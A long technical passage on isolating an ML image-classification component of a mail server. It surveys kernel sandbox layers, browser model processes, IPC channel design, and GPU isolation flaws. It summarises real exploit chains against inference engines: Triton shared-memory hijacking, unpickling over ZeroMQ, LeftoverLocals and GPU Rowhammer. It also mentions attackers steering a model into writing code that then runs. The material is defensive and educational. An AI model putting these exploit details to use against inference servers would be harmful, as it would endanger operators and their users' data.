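The launcher can apply the final limits from outside. A control group, or cgroup, caps the memory and number of processes for the component and everything it starts. Per-process limits, called rlimits, cap resources such as open files, the size of written files and processor time. The processor-time limit covers the whole life of the process, so if each image took 50 ms, a limit of 300 seconds would kill the component after 6,000 images. A long-running component therefore needs a deadline for each message, which the mail server must enforce by killing and restarting the component.

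The operator should also cap restarts, because each one can give an attacker another guess at the memory layout, as in the vLLM media flaw.

### What must happen before the lockdown

Each restriction can break later setup steps. A seccomp filter installed first may block the calls that create namespaces or apply Landlock. The component also needs its libraries loaded into memory before it loses access to their directories.

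On a machine with a graphics card, the driver also has to load its libraries before the process loses its privileges. Chromium's start-up code for its on-device model service loads the machine-learning library and then, on Linux, ChromeOS and Windows, creates and destroys a test device on each suitable graphics card. This makes the driver load its libraries. On Linux, the code also starts a broker, a separate process that opens files from a fixed list for the sandboxed process.

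Such lists are easy to get wrong. Chromium's *ondevice* reports that the developers reused their rules for graphics processes but had to add a file listing the processor cores in use, because XNNPACK, a library that runs neural networks on ordinary processors, needs to read it. Image decoders can cause the same problem when they load support for a rare format only on first use. The mail server's operator should therefore test the locked-down component with a sample of every format it accepts.

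Code that runs before the lockdown still has the privileges that the lockdown removes, so it must not handle an attacker's data. Chromium keeps its pre-sandbox code in a separate file so that security reviewers see every change to it. The launcher can open the weights file before the lockdown, but the component should parse it afterwards, because a malicious file could exploit the parser.

Threads complicate this order. Landlock applies to the thread that requests it and to that thread's future children, but not to other threads already running. Inference libraries often start a pool of threads as soon as they load, and any threads started before Landlock is applied would stay unrestricted. Newer kernels have a flag that applies Landlock to every thread in the process, and seccomp has had a similar flag for longer. On an older kernel, the developer has to delay starting the thread pool until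 after Landlock is applied.

*Security*, a documentation page for llamafile, which packages a model and its inference engine in one file, describes a test that checks every thread of the running server for the seccomp filter. By default, this filter prevents the server from opening outbound connections, writing files or starting programs, but the server can still read any file its user ID can. The `--confine-reads` option adds Landlock to restrict those reads.

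But llamafile turns the sandbox off whenever it uses a graphics card, because the drivers need access to devices that its filters don't cover. The page calls this "the common production case". Chromium's sandbox works with a graphics card, but it needs separate rules for AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware. An operator without time to write such rules can at least apply all the restrictions to a separate decoder process, which doesn't need the card.

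### When the kernel lacks a layer

mistral.rs, an open-source inference engine written in Rust, can run Python code that a language model writes. An attacker who steers the model can therefore choose code to run without finding a memory error first. mistral.rs puts the code in a separate Python process and, on Linux, applies most of the steps above.

mistral.rs' *Sandbox* lists the layers in order. mistral.rs removes all but ten environment variables, limits the number of processes, creates namespaces, applies Landlock, sets the remaining rlimits and finally installs a seccomp filter. The filter forbids 26 system calls, plus three more on x86-64 processors, and leaves the rest open. This is a much looser filter than an image decoder could have, but Python programs vary too much for a short list of permitted calls. The default limits include 2,048 MB of memory and 300 seconds of processor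 time, and the code can make network connections only within the machine.

According to mistral.rs' *Code execution design*, the Python process always runs as the same user as the engine. It appears to be root inside its user namespace, but it still has the engine's user ID in the rest of the system. Landlock makes up for much of this by limiting the files the code can open. However, the isolation layers listed in the design include no restriction on signals, so the code may be able to stop the engine.

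The separate process also does not get its own view of other processes. mistral.rs requests one from inside a process that already exists, and on Linux such a request affects only that process's future children. Fixing this would take a separate launcher program.

How many of these layers apply depends on the machine. On the command line, mistral.rs defaults to a mode called `auto`, which skips any layer the kernel lacks and applies the rest. On a kernel without Landlock, the Python code could read every file the engine can. If the system disables unprivileged namespaces, the code can reach the whole network even when the operator has chosen the setting that restricts it to the local machine. Container software often blocks new namespaces by default, so running mistral.rs in a container for extra safety can disable one of its own layers.

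The `on` mode reports an error when isolation is missing, but the two pages differ on which missing layers cause the error. One says any missing Landlock, seccomp or namespace layer does, while the other mentions only file isolation and whatever network isolation the operator asked for. The cgroup limits are optional, and mistral.rs silently skips them if they are unavailable. A developer who embeds mistral.rs as a library gets no sandbox unless they pass in a policy.

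mistral.rs says the sandbox is for a confused or jailbroken model and is no substitute for stronger isolation against a determined attacker. For sensitive deployments, it recommends running the engine itself under a dedicated user in a container or virtual machine.

Other programs fall back in the same way. Moltis' *Sandbox Backends* describes an automatic mode that runs commands in a virtual machine or a container if either is available. Otherwise, it uses a cleaned environment and rlimits, without file isolation. If that option is also unavailable, it runs commands with no isolation.

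Salaün strongly encourages developers to use whatever Landlock features the running kernel has, because they can't know which kernel their users will have and partial protection is better than none. This makes sense for widely distributed software, but the mail server's operator knows which kernel the server runs and can treat a missing layer as a fatal error. Sandlock, a sandboxing tool, lists the minimum kernel versions as Linux 5.13 for Landlock's file rules, 6.7 for its TCP rules and 6.12 for its limits on signals and some Unix sockets. The operator can also check a running process's `status` entry in /proc to see whether it has `no_new_privs` and a seccomp filter.

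### Windows, macOS and Android

Windows keeps a process's identity and rights in a token. Reis and colleagues describe how Chrome's first sandbox started its restricted process with a reduced token and a separate, invisible desktop, which kept it away from other programs' windows. The sandbox also used a job object, which can limit a group of processes much as a cgroup does. The restricted process could not open font files, so the main process loaded them beforehand into a system-wide cache that the restricted process could read. Later versions of Windows added AppContainer, which denies an application most files and network access unless it has a matching permission.

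On macOS, a program can start another program under a profile for Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. mistral.rs uses a profile that denies everything by default except the system files Python needs, a working directory and the chosen network access. On macOS, mistral.rs does not enforce its caps on memory, processor time or process count, and the project advises operators who need those caps to use a container or virtual machine.

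Android gives each app its own Linux user ID at installation. An app can also declare a service to be an isolated process, which runs under a different ID with none of the app's permissions, making it a good place to run an image decoder.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

After the eight steps, an attacker can reach the rest of the machine only by finding a flaw in the kernel, the graphics driver or the mail server's handling of replies. The kernel is the largest of these, with 40 million lines of C according to the engineer's blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, though a single machine runs only a fraction of them. Stronger forms of isolation put another layer between the component and the kernel.

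| Arrangement | What handles the component's system calls | What the attacker must break next |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process | The machine's kernel, for a short list of calls | Kernel code behind those calls |
| Container with default settings | The machine's kernel, for a long list of calls | Kernel code behind those calls, or a mistake in the container's configuration |
| gVisor | A second kernel, written in Go, that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor's kernel, then the machine's kernel through the few calls gVisor may make |
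| MicroVM | A complete Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine | Usually the inner kernel, then the software or hardware that runs the virtual machine |

A container uses the same kernel features as the steps above, so it isn't necessarily stronger than a sandboxed process. With default settings it is often weaker, because they have to suit many programs and usually leave network access on. A container also doesn't protect the mail server and its image component from each other if both run inside it.

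gVisor and microVMs add more. A flaw in Linux's handling of some unusual system call may be useless against gVisor, which handles the call in its own memory-safe code. In a microVM, the attacker can take over the inner kernel and still have only the virtual machine. Both take more memory and start-up time than a process, and gVisor makes programs with many system calls slower. All four rows also assume that the component has no graphics card, because access to one exposes the driver.

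For a company's own mail server, the sandboxed process is probably enough, as long as the operator installs kernel updates promptly. A hosting firm that runs mail for many customers has good reason to put each customer's component in a microVM, because one kernel flaw could otherwise expose all of them.

### Where Chrome and Firefox run their models

Both browsers keep on-device models out of their main process. Ade (2019), in *The Chromium Chronicle #5*, explains that Chrome's main process has no sandbox, so a bug there could give an attacker control of the whole device. Chrome runs its models in a separate service, which has its own sandbox type and receives the weights as open files. Chromium's code describes this service as loading trusted models that may process untrustworthy data, as the mail server also does.

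The separate process has not always had a sandbox. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for Chrome 128 in 2024, lists on-device model execution as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux other than ChromeOS. It was sandboxed on the other platforms. Chromium's newer start-up code contains all the preparations for a sandbox on Linux, so the Linux entry may be out of date, but the code alone doesn't show that the sandbox is switched on for ordinary users. Chromium rates security bugs by the least protected platform they affect, so a flaw in the service is rated as more serious if it affects even one platform without the sandbox.

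*Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (2025) describes the first of Firefox's two arrangements, which runs models in a dedicated content process, the type Firefox uses for web pages. Mozilla's *Architecture* gives two reasons for the separation: inference should have as few privileges as possible, and it uses so much memory that Android may kill the process running it, and losing the model is better than losing the browser. The content process contains a JavaScript engine because some inference libraries need one.

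The second arrangement is for compiled libraries that use the graphics card. Mozilla's *HWInference* describes a process with a sandbox like that of Firefox's graphics process, but without access to the display or fonts. The process receives the model file as an open descriptor. It runs no JavaScript, so Mozilla expects to eventually remove its ability to create new executable code on macOS, which would make a memory error harder to exploit.

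An earlier version of Mozilla's *HWInference* had one such process for the whole browser. Mozilla now runs two under the same sandbox rules, one for requests from web pages and one for the browser's own features. The second handles page text and prompts from many sites, and Mozilla did not want that data in a process that a compromised web page could reach. Firefox stops restarting either process after a set number of unexpected exits in a row. A mail server that uses the same model on strangers' attachments and its users' unsent drafts could follow Mozilla's example by running a separate copy for the drafts.

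## Designing the channel between the two processes

A component with almost no privileges still has to send the mail server a reply, and the server has to read it. An attacker who takes over the image model controls every byte of that reply. If the server's code for reading replies has a memory error, the attacker may be able to take over the server without breaking the sandbox.

Lefeuvre and colleagues use the term interface safety for the validation of all data and function calls that cross the boundary. Programs usually lack it when developers first split them. While the decoder was a library, the mail server had no reason to check a length the decoder returned, because a compromised decoder could overwrite the server's memory anyway. After the split, the same unchecked length lets a compromised decoder attack the server. Narayan and colleagues made numerous such mistakes while sandboxing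 Firefox's libraries, and found many of the resulting bugs only after they had built a tool to detect them.

Firefox mistakenly gave its JPEG library pointers to Firefox's own objects, which would have revealed to an attacker where Firefox's code was in memory. It also let the library call certain Firefox functions, including the error-handling function. A compromised library could call that function before Firefox had stored the address where execution should resume, and so redirect Firefox to code of the attacker's choice.

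The mail server can avoid both problems because it needs only one request and one reply per attachment, with no pointers and no calls back into the server. It should also send only the image. The component doesn't need the sender's address or the text of the message, and leaving them out keeps a compromised component from leaking them.

### Copied messages and shared memory

When the component writes its reply into a pipe, the kernel copies the bytes into its own buffer and then into the server's memory. After that, the component cannot change them. Shared memory avoids this copying, but the component can change a byte while the server is reading it.

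GitVerse's *multiprocessing.shared_memory*, a copy of Python's documentation, says shared memory has significant performance benefits over sending the data in messages, but the benefit would be small on the mail server. An image of 224 by 224 pixels at three bytes per pixel is 150,528 bytes. At the 10 GB per second assumed earlier, two copies take about 30 µs, or 0.06% of the 50 ms needed for inference. A Linux pipe holds 64 KB by default, so the sender also has to wait for the reader to make room, which adds a few process switches. An inference engine that moves many large tensors every second would benefit more from shared memory.

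| Channel | Copies | What the component can do while the server reads |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe or socket | Two | Delay the bytes it has not yet sent |
| Shared memory that both sides can write | None | Change any byte |
| Shared memory that only the server can write | None | Nothing, but the reply needs another channel |
| Sealed shared memory | None | Nothing, if the server has confirmed the seals |

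Linux offers the last option through the `memfd_create` system call, which creates a region of memory that has a file descriptor but no name in the file system. After filling the region, the component can add a seal that makes the kernel reject all further writes. The kernel will not apply this seal while any process has a writable shared mapping of the region. The server has to itself check for the seal before it reads anything. It should also require the seal that prevents shrinking, because if the component shortens the region, a read past the new end raises a signal that normally terminates the server.

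### A length that changes after the check

The most common mistake with shared memory is the double fetch, in which a program reads a value once to check it and again to use it. Suppose the decoder writes a length, followed by that many bytes of pixels, to a region it shares with the mail server. The server has a private buffer of 150,528 bytes.

1. The compromised decoder writes a length of 1,000.
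2. The server reads the length, compares it with 150,528 and accepts it.
3. Another thread in the decoder changes the length to 10 million.
4. The server reads the length again and copies 10 million bytes, which overwrites whatever lies beyond its buffer.

The attacker has to make the change within a very short time, perhaps a few nanoseconds. But they can try again with every message, and the server wouldn't notice a change that comes too late.

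To prevent this, the server copies the length into its own memory once, checks the copy and uses only the copy afterwards. If several fields in the message depend on each other, the server should copy all of them before checking any. In C, the developer must also mark the shared value as volatile or read it with an atomic operation. Otherwise the compiler may turn one read in the source code into two in the machine code, because it assumes no other program changes ordinary variables.

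Narayan and colleagues found a double fetch in Firefox's handling of decoded JPEG rows. Firefox checked that the current row number was below the image's height, then read the number again to calculate where in memory to write the next row of pixels. An attacker who changed the number between the two reads could make Firefox write the pixels outside the buffer. These reads were only a few lines apart, but in other double fetches the reads were in different functions, with writes in between, and passing a private copy around became unmanageable. Narayan and colleagues added a `freeze` operation, which keeps a private copy of the value and checks that the shared original still matches the copy each time Firefox uses the value.

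Some shared data doesn't need to be copied. Narayan and colleagues let Firefox use decoded pixels directly from shared memory, since any byte is a valid colour value. If an attacker changes a pixel while Firefox is using it, the picture looks wrong, but a compromised decoder could cause that anyway.

### How outsiders could reach Triton's private channel

In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz examined Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference engine, which already ran Python models in a separate process. The problem they found started with a client on the network, not with a compromised model.

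Triton passes each request to a backend, a module that runs models from a particular framework. Its Python backend consists of C++ code that handles requests and a second process, called the stub, that loads and runs the model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that the two exchange data through a named region of shared memory. On Linux, such a region appears as a file in `/dev/shm`. The region's name included a long identifier, and the channel's privacy depended on outsiders not knowing it.

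A client could learn the shared memory region's name by sending a very large request. When the backend could not enlarge the region enough to hold the request, it returned an error message containing the region's full name.

Triton also has a public interface for shared memory. A client on the same machine can create a region and register its name with Triton, which then reads inputs from the region and writes outputs to it. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* requires the client to create the region before registering it, but Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore register the backend's private region and use ordinary inference requests to read and change its contents. The attack also worked from another machine because Triton itself opened the region.

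The region also held data structures containing pointers and the message queue between the two processes. An attacker could forge messages, or change a pointer to make the backend access memory outside the region. Wiz concluded that the chain could let an attacker without a login take control of the whole server, including its models and its users' data, but withheld the details of the last step.

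Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang found similar flaws for the Pwn2Own hacking contest and reported them before Wiz published its findings. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes an error message that revealed sensitive information. Its *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a crafted message between the processes that wrote past the end of a buffer and could let an attacker run code as root. Neither advisory gives a CVE number, so it isn't clear how far these flaws overlap with Wiz's, but they make Wiz's conclusion about code execution more credible.

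Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. On 4 August, NVIDIA published a security bulletin and the fix, version 25.07 of the server and the Python backend. The chain received three CVE identifiers, and a related flaw received a fourth in September. The descriptions and scores in the table come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) and *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), NKI's *CVE-2025-23334* and Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329*.

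| Flaw | Description | Score out of 10 | Design rule it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | A very large request exceeds the shared memory limit and may disclose information | 7.5 | Keep internal names and addresses out of replies to clients |
| CVE-2025-23319 | A request causes a write outside the intended memory | 8.1 | Check every length and pointer taken from the channel before writing |
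| CVE-2025-23334 | A request causes a read outside the intended memory | 5.9 | Make the same checks before reading |
| CVE-2025-23329 | An attacker identifies and accesses the backend's shared region and corrupts memory | 7.5 | Let only the two processes reach the channel |

Wiz does not match the three original identifiers to the steps of its chain. The first clearly corresponds to the leaked name, but none obviously corresponds to the missing ownership check, which turned the leak into access. The missing check broke the same rule as CVE-2025-23329.

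CVE-2025-23329 became public on 17 September 2025 and affects Triton versions before 25.08. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) classifies it as improper access control that could cause denial of service. The description suggests that outsiders could still find and reach the region after NVIDIA's first fix. Version 25.08 is no longer enough, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) reports newer vulnerabilities in versions up to 26.06.

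NVD's *CVE-2024-0088 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in Triton's shared memory interface that let a user cause improper memory access over the network. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-0116* describes another, in which a user could release a shared memory region while Triton was still using it, which caused a read outside valid memory. A host program that accepts shared memory from another process must keep its own reference to the region until it has finished using it.

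Stricter file permissions on the region would not have stopped Wiz's attack, because Triton was allowed to open the region and the attacker got Triton to open it on their behalf (a confused deputy attack). If the two processes had shared an unnamed region and passed its descriptor between them, the attacker would have had no name to register. Operators can also remove the public interface. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* notes that the ready-made server enables all its features, including shared memory, and advises operators to expose only what they need. It also warns that Triton provides no security sandbox for model code, even when a backend runs that code in a separate process.

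### Pickle between processes

A developer can lose the benefit of a separate process by choosing the wrong message format. If the mail server reads replies with pickle, a compromised component can send instructions instead of a verdict, and Python will run them inside the mail server with the server's privileges.

Developers can easily use pickle on this channel by accident, because Python's `multiprocessing` module, the obvious tool for moving a model into another process, uses it for queues and for the `send` and `recv` methods of connections. The `recv_bytes` method returns plain bytes instead, and the caller can set a maximum length.

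Several inference engines made the same mistake of unpickling messages received over a network. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces it to `recv_pyobj`, a function in the Python library for ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging system, that unpickles each message as soon as it arrives. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running its language models, used the function on a connection that required no login, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. They then found nearly identical code in other engines.

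| Engine | Flaw | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old V0 engine unrepaired; the newer V1 engine is unaffected |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check of each message's sender in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
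| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Had not fixed it when Oligo published its report |
| SGLang | None listed in Oligo's report | Made incomplete fixes |

The Hacker News (2025) adds that the Python library for ZeroMQ has also addressed the issue.

Oligo attributes the repeated vulnerability to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both for its server. Oligo also demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max. Its claim that thousands of ZeroMQ connections are exposed on the internet is weaker evidence, because it found them by the opening bytes that all ZeroMQ connections share. Those bytes don't show whether the program behind a connection uses pickle.

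The vLLM flaw is the clearest example of how pickle undoes separation. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the secondary machines unpickle data that the primary one sends. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30165*, the flaw is an "escalation point" because an attacker who takes over the primary machine can then run code on all the others. The machines have separate kernels as well as separate processes, but this would not stop the attack.

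Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because V1 became the default, but the maintainers decided not to repair V0. According to vLLM's advisory, which DKCERT's *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* reproduces, the change would have been invasive, V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the maintainers expected few people to use it across several machines. They advised anyone who did to keep the machines on a secure network. OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* (2025) describes another vLLM problem, in which the primary machine offered its ZeroMQ connection on every network interface, including any that outsiders could reach.

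SGLang's developers kept using pickle. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two more flaws in which SGLang unpickled unauthenticated ZeroMQ messages, one in its image and video generation module and one in a feature that spreads work over several machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives the first flaw a severity of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. Orca Security, which reported the flaws, had received no response from the maintainers when it published its findings. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another flaw, which had no patch at the time.

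The fixes in the table protect against different attackers. TensorRT-LLM now uses an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two differ. This stops an outsider who doesn't have the key, but a compromised component needs the key to send legitimate messages, so it can also sign a malicious pickle. Encrypting the connection has the same limit. JSON and msgpack protect against both attackers because their messages contain no instructions, although the host program still has to check the values.

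### Types that mark untrusted data

A developer can check a single number by hand, but Firefox exchanges large structures with its decoders, and its developers have to find every place where a value needs checking. Narayan and colleagues designed RLBox so that the C++ compiler finds most of these places.

RLBox gives every value from the sandbox a tainted type, so an integer becomes a `tainted<int>`. The program can add two tainted integers, but the result is also tainted. If a developer uses a tainted value in an `if` condition, or where the program expects an ordinary integer, the compiler reports an error. To convert a tainted value to an ordinary one, the developer writes a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns it with its ordinary type.

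RLBox automatically checks that every pointer from the sandbox points to the sandbox's own memory, so Firefox cannot be tricked into overwriting its own data through one. Anything Firefox reads through such a pointer is also tainted. The compiler rejects code that would pass one of Firefox's own pointers into the sandbox.

For the six libraries, RLBox inserted 138 pointer checks and identified 100 places where Firefox had to validate other data. Many of these places could share a validator, so the developers wrote only 35, averaging two to four lines depending on the library. They still had to think about what each validator should check. For the JPEG row number, a validator could check either that the resulting address leaves room for one more row in Firefox's buffer or that the row number does not exceed the image's height, the limit in the library's specification. The second check is safe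 only if the rest of Firefox's code works correctly whenever the library follows its specification. The first is easier to review because it directly checks the property that protects Firefox's memory.

The compiler can also catch a validator that would be vulnerable to a double fetch. If a developer applies the basic validation method to data in shared memory, the program does not compile. The developer has to use `copyAndVerify` instead, which copies the data before validating it.

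RLBox cannot verify that a validator makes the right check. Developers can also remove the mark without a check by calling `unsafeUnverified`. Skipping the check is reasonable for pixels and lets developers convert a program gradually, but a reviewer should search for every remaining use. C++ also lets developers bypass the types deliberately.

The same idea works in the mail server without RLBox. The function that reads the component's reply can return a type that only the validator can convert into a score.

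### The mail server's messages

Suppose the operator runs a fresh decoder process for each attachment and one long-running inference process. The mail server passes data between them over pipes, so neither has a direct connection to the other.

| Message | Contents | Size | What the mail server checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server to decoder | The attachment | At most 20 MB | The size, before sending |
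| Decoder to server | 224 by 224 pixels, three bytes each | Exactly 150,528 bytes | The size, and that nothing follows |
| Server to inference process | The same pixels | Exactly 150,528 bytes | Nothing further |
| Inference process to server | One 32-bit floating-point number, the probability that the image is harmful | Exactly 4 bytes | That it is a number from 0 to 1 |

The decoder always resizes the image to the same dimensions, so its reply contains no width, height or length for an attacker to falsify. Every possible byte is a valid colour value. The server reads the pixels into a fixed-size buffer and forwards them without interpreting them.

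The score needs more care because some 32-bit patterns stand for infinity or for "not a number" (NaN), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false. If the server blocks an attachment when `score > 0.5`, a NaN gets the attachment delivered. A range check can fail for the same reason: `score < 0 or score > 1` is false for NaN, so code that rejects a score on that condition accepts it. The check should state what is allowed and reject everything else:

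```python
def read_score(pipe, deadline):
    data = read_exactly(pipe, 4, deadline)  # error if late or cut short
    score = struct.unpack("<f", data)[0]
    if not (0.0 <= score <= 1.0):           # also rejects NaN
        raise BadReply()
    return score
```

In C or C++, the operator should also avoid compiling this code with `-ffast-math`, which lets the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it may remove the check. Switching to JSON would not keep NaN out, since Python's standard JSON reader accepts it by default. The attacker can still choose a score that passes these checks.

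Each exchange needs a deadline that covers sending as well as receiving, perhaps two seconds when inference normally takes 50 ms. The pixels don't fit into a pipe's 64 KB buffer, so a component that stops reading could otherwise leave the server stuck in a write. The deadline should also apply to the whole reply, so that a component cannot extend it by sending one byte at a time. If the component exits while the server is writing, Linux sends the server SIGPIPE, a signal that terminates it by default. A server written in C must ignore or handle this signal, or an attacker could stop the mail service by crashing the component.

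When the server kills a process that has missed its deadline, it should also discard the pipes. Otherwise, the server might mistake a late score for one attachment for the score of the next. Numbering the messages prevents accidental mix-ups, but a compromised component can put any number on its reply.

The operator also has to decide what happens to the message when the check can't be completed. An attacker can cause this at will by sending a file that crashes the decoder. If the server then delivered the attachment unchecked, the attacker could easily bypass the filter. If it stopped accepting mail after every failure, one malformed image could interrupt the service for everyone.

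A reasonable rule is to hold back the attachment that failed and deliver the rest of the message with a note. The server should not keep retrying the same file, for the same reason that restarts need a cap. It can then send a known harmless test image through both processes. If that fails too, the fault is probably in the component, and the server can answer new messages with images with a temporary error. Sending servers normally keep the message and retry, often for several days, so the operator has time to repair the component without losing mail. The rule will sometimes hold back a harmless picture in an odd format, so users need a way to request it.

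## Checking what the two sides still share: kernel, GPU and batch workers

The mail server and its image component now have separate memory, user IDs and files, and they exchange only a few messages of fixed size. But they still share a kernel and often a graphics card. If a single inference process classifies everyone's images, the server's users share that process too. An attacker may be able to use any of these shared parts to get from the component to the rest of the machine, or from one user's data to another's.

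### One kernel for every process

The kernel stores the page tables, user IDs, Landlock rules and seccomp filters of every process on the machine. An attacker who can run code in the kernel or write to its memory can change any of these. For example, they could give the component root's user ID or map the mail server's memory into it. The same kernel also enforces the limits of every container, so one kernel flaw can defeat the isolation of every process and container on the machine, however carefully the operator configured them.

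Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a bug in the Linux kernel's pipe code disclosed in March 2022, let a process overwrite the kernel's cached copy of any file it could read, even without permission to write to it. If eight inference processes had mapped the same weights file read-only, an attacker in one could have changed the weights for the other seven.

The attack needed `splice` or a related system call, which moves data between a file and a pipe inside the kernel. A filter that allowed the decoder only a short list of system calls would have blocked the attack, although the kernel flaw would have remained. Such a filter doesn't protect against flaws in the calls it permits, so the operator still has to install kernel updates promptly or use gVisor or a microVM to put a second kernel between the decoder and the host kernel.

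### How a process reaches the graphics card

On Linux, a graphics card (GPU) appears as a few device files. A program opens them and sends requests with `ioctl`, a system call that passes the driver a request number and usually a pointer to a larger structure. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's driver handles these requests inside the kernel, where it allocates GPU memory, switches between programs, submits commands and transfers data. A seccomp filter can check the request number but not the structure, so a component that uses the card can still send complicated data to a large body of kernel code.

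The GPU keeps processes apart much as the CPU does. Each process's GPU context has its own virtual addresses, which hardware on the card translates using page tables that the driver sets up. These page tables are in the card's memory, sometimes close to users' data, and attackers later targeted them for that reason.

By default, programs from different processes take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA has two ways to run them at the same time. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes submit work through a shared server program. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware of some data-centre GPUs into partitions. The table follows NVIDIA's *Concepts*, *When to Use MPS* and *Introduction*.

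| | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Separate address spaces | Separate address spaces and separate hardware paths to memory |
| Fatal errors | Affect every process on the same card | Stay within the partition |
| Caches and memory bandwidth | Shared | Divided in hardware |
| Maximum per card | 48 or 60, depending on the page | 7 |

MPS protects the confidentiality of GPU memory much better than it protects availability. If one process causes a fatal GPU fault, MPS reports the fault to every process on that card without indicating which one caused it. All of them have to exit before the card accepts new work. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) say this weakness has limited the use of MPS where customers share a cluster, and they designed a version that stops the most common memory faults from spreading.

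MPS also conflicts with two measures that protect the mail server. The mail server should kill a component that misses its deadline, but according to NVIDIA, killing a process during its GPU work can leave other processes hanging or corrupt their data. The deadline code would first have to end the process's GPU work with a special MPS command. Separate user IDs are also a problem, because MPS normally accepts only processes with the same user ID as the MPS server. A different mode accepts several user IDs, but NVIDIA describes it as "dropping isolation between users".

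MIG has neither problem. NVIDIA states that each partition has its own cache banks, memory controllers and address buses, so one partition cannot slow down another by saturating the memory. An operator can divide a partition's computing units further, but the subdivisions share the partition's memory. These claims are NVIDIA's own, and they depend on the driver and hardware working correctly.

### LeftoverLocals

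*LeftoverLocals*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2024, describes a failure of some GPUs to keep processes apart (CVE-2023-4969). Programs on a GPU store intermediate results in a small, fast memory area called local memory. The affected GPUs did not clear this area between programs, so the next program could read what the previous one had left there.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a 7-billion-parameter language model in llama.cpp. A second process recovered about 5.5 MB each time the card ran a GPU program, or about 181 MB per query, and reconstructed the model's answer with few errors. The attack worked across containers and needed no privileges beyond access to the card. The researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's calculations with a more typical version that kept its whole input in local memory, so the attack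 might not have worked as well on the unmodified program.

Researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and observed the leak on Apple, AMD and Qualcomm hardware, but not on the Intel hardware they tested. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected.

By the time of the disclosure, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had one for some devices, and Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors but apparently not the M2 MacBook Air. AMD took longer. Its *GPU Memory Leaks* lists fixes from May 2024 onwards, with the Windows driver for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the demonstration, following in June 2025. The fix is a mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the card and clears its registers between them. It is off by default because it slows down shared cards, so an operator who runs components for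 different users on one AMD card needs both the updated driver and the mode turned on.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The software that gives a container access to the card can also have flaws. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the card's device files and driver libraries available inside a container, and does part of this work on the host with root privileges while the container starts. Wiz found two serious flaws in the toolkit. Because both were in software, they affected Linux machines that used the toolkit with any NVIDIA card.

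CVE-2024-0132, which NVIDIA disclosed in September 2024, affected the NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to version 1.16.1 in its default configuration. The toolkit checked something and used it later, after it could have changed, much like a double fetch in shared memory. A malicious container image could exploit this to reach the host's file system. Version 1.16.2 fixed the flaw incompletely. NVIDIA disclosed a bypass as CVE-2025-23359 and fixed it in version 1.17.4.

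CVE-2025-23266 followed in July 2025 and affected versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. A malicious image could influence one of the toolkit's set-up programs and run code with elevated privileges on the host. Wiz demonstrated this with an image that had a three-line build file.

Both flaws require the attacker to supply the container image. Someone who sends a picture to the mail server can't do that, even after taking over the component, because the toolkit has finished its work by then. Hosting companies that started customers' own container images on GPU machines were much more exposed, because one customer could have reached all the others on the same machine.

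### Bit flips in GPU memory

The newest attacks on GPUs use Rowhammer, which changes memory without writing to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there flips. Page tables cannot prevent this, because the attacker accesses only memory they are allowed to use.

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects data by storing extra bits with it. On these cards, the extra bits are thought to correct one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. An IOMMU is hardware that protects the computer's main memory by restricting which parts a device such as a GPU can access.

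| Attack | Year | Card | What the researchers showed | Protections that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | RTX A6000 | Reduced the accuracy of another user's model | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | 2026 | RTX A6000 | Read and changed all of the computer's main memory | ECC, IOMMU |
| GeForge | 2026 | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Largely the same, by a different route | ECC, IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | RTX A6000 | Gained root access to the machine | ECC |
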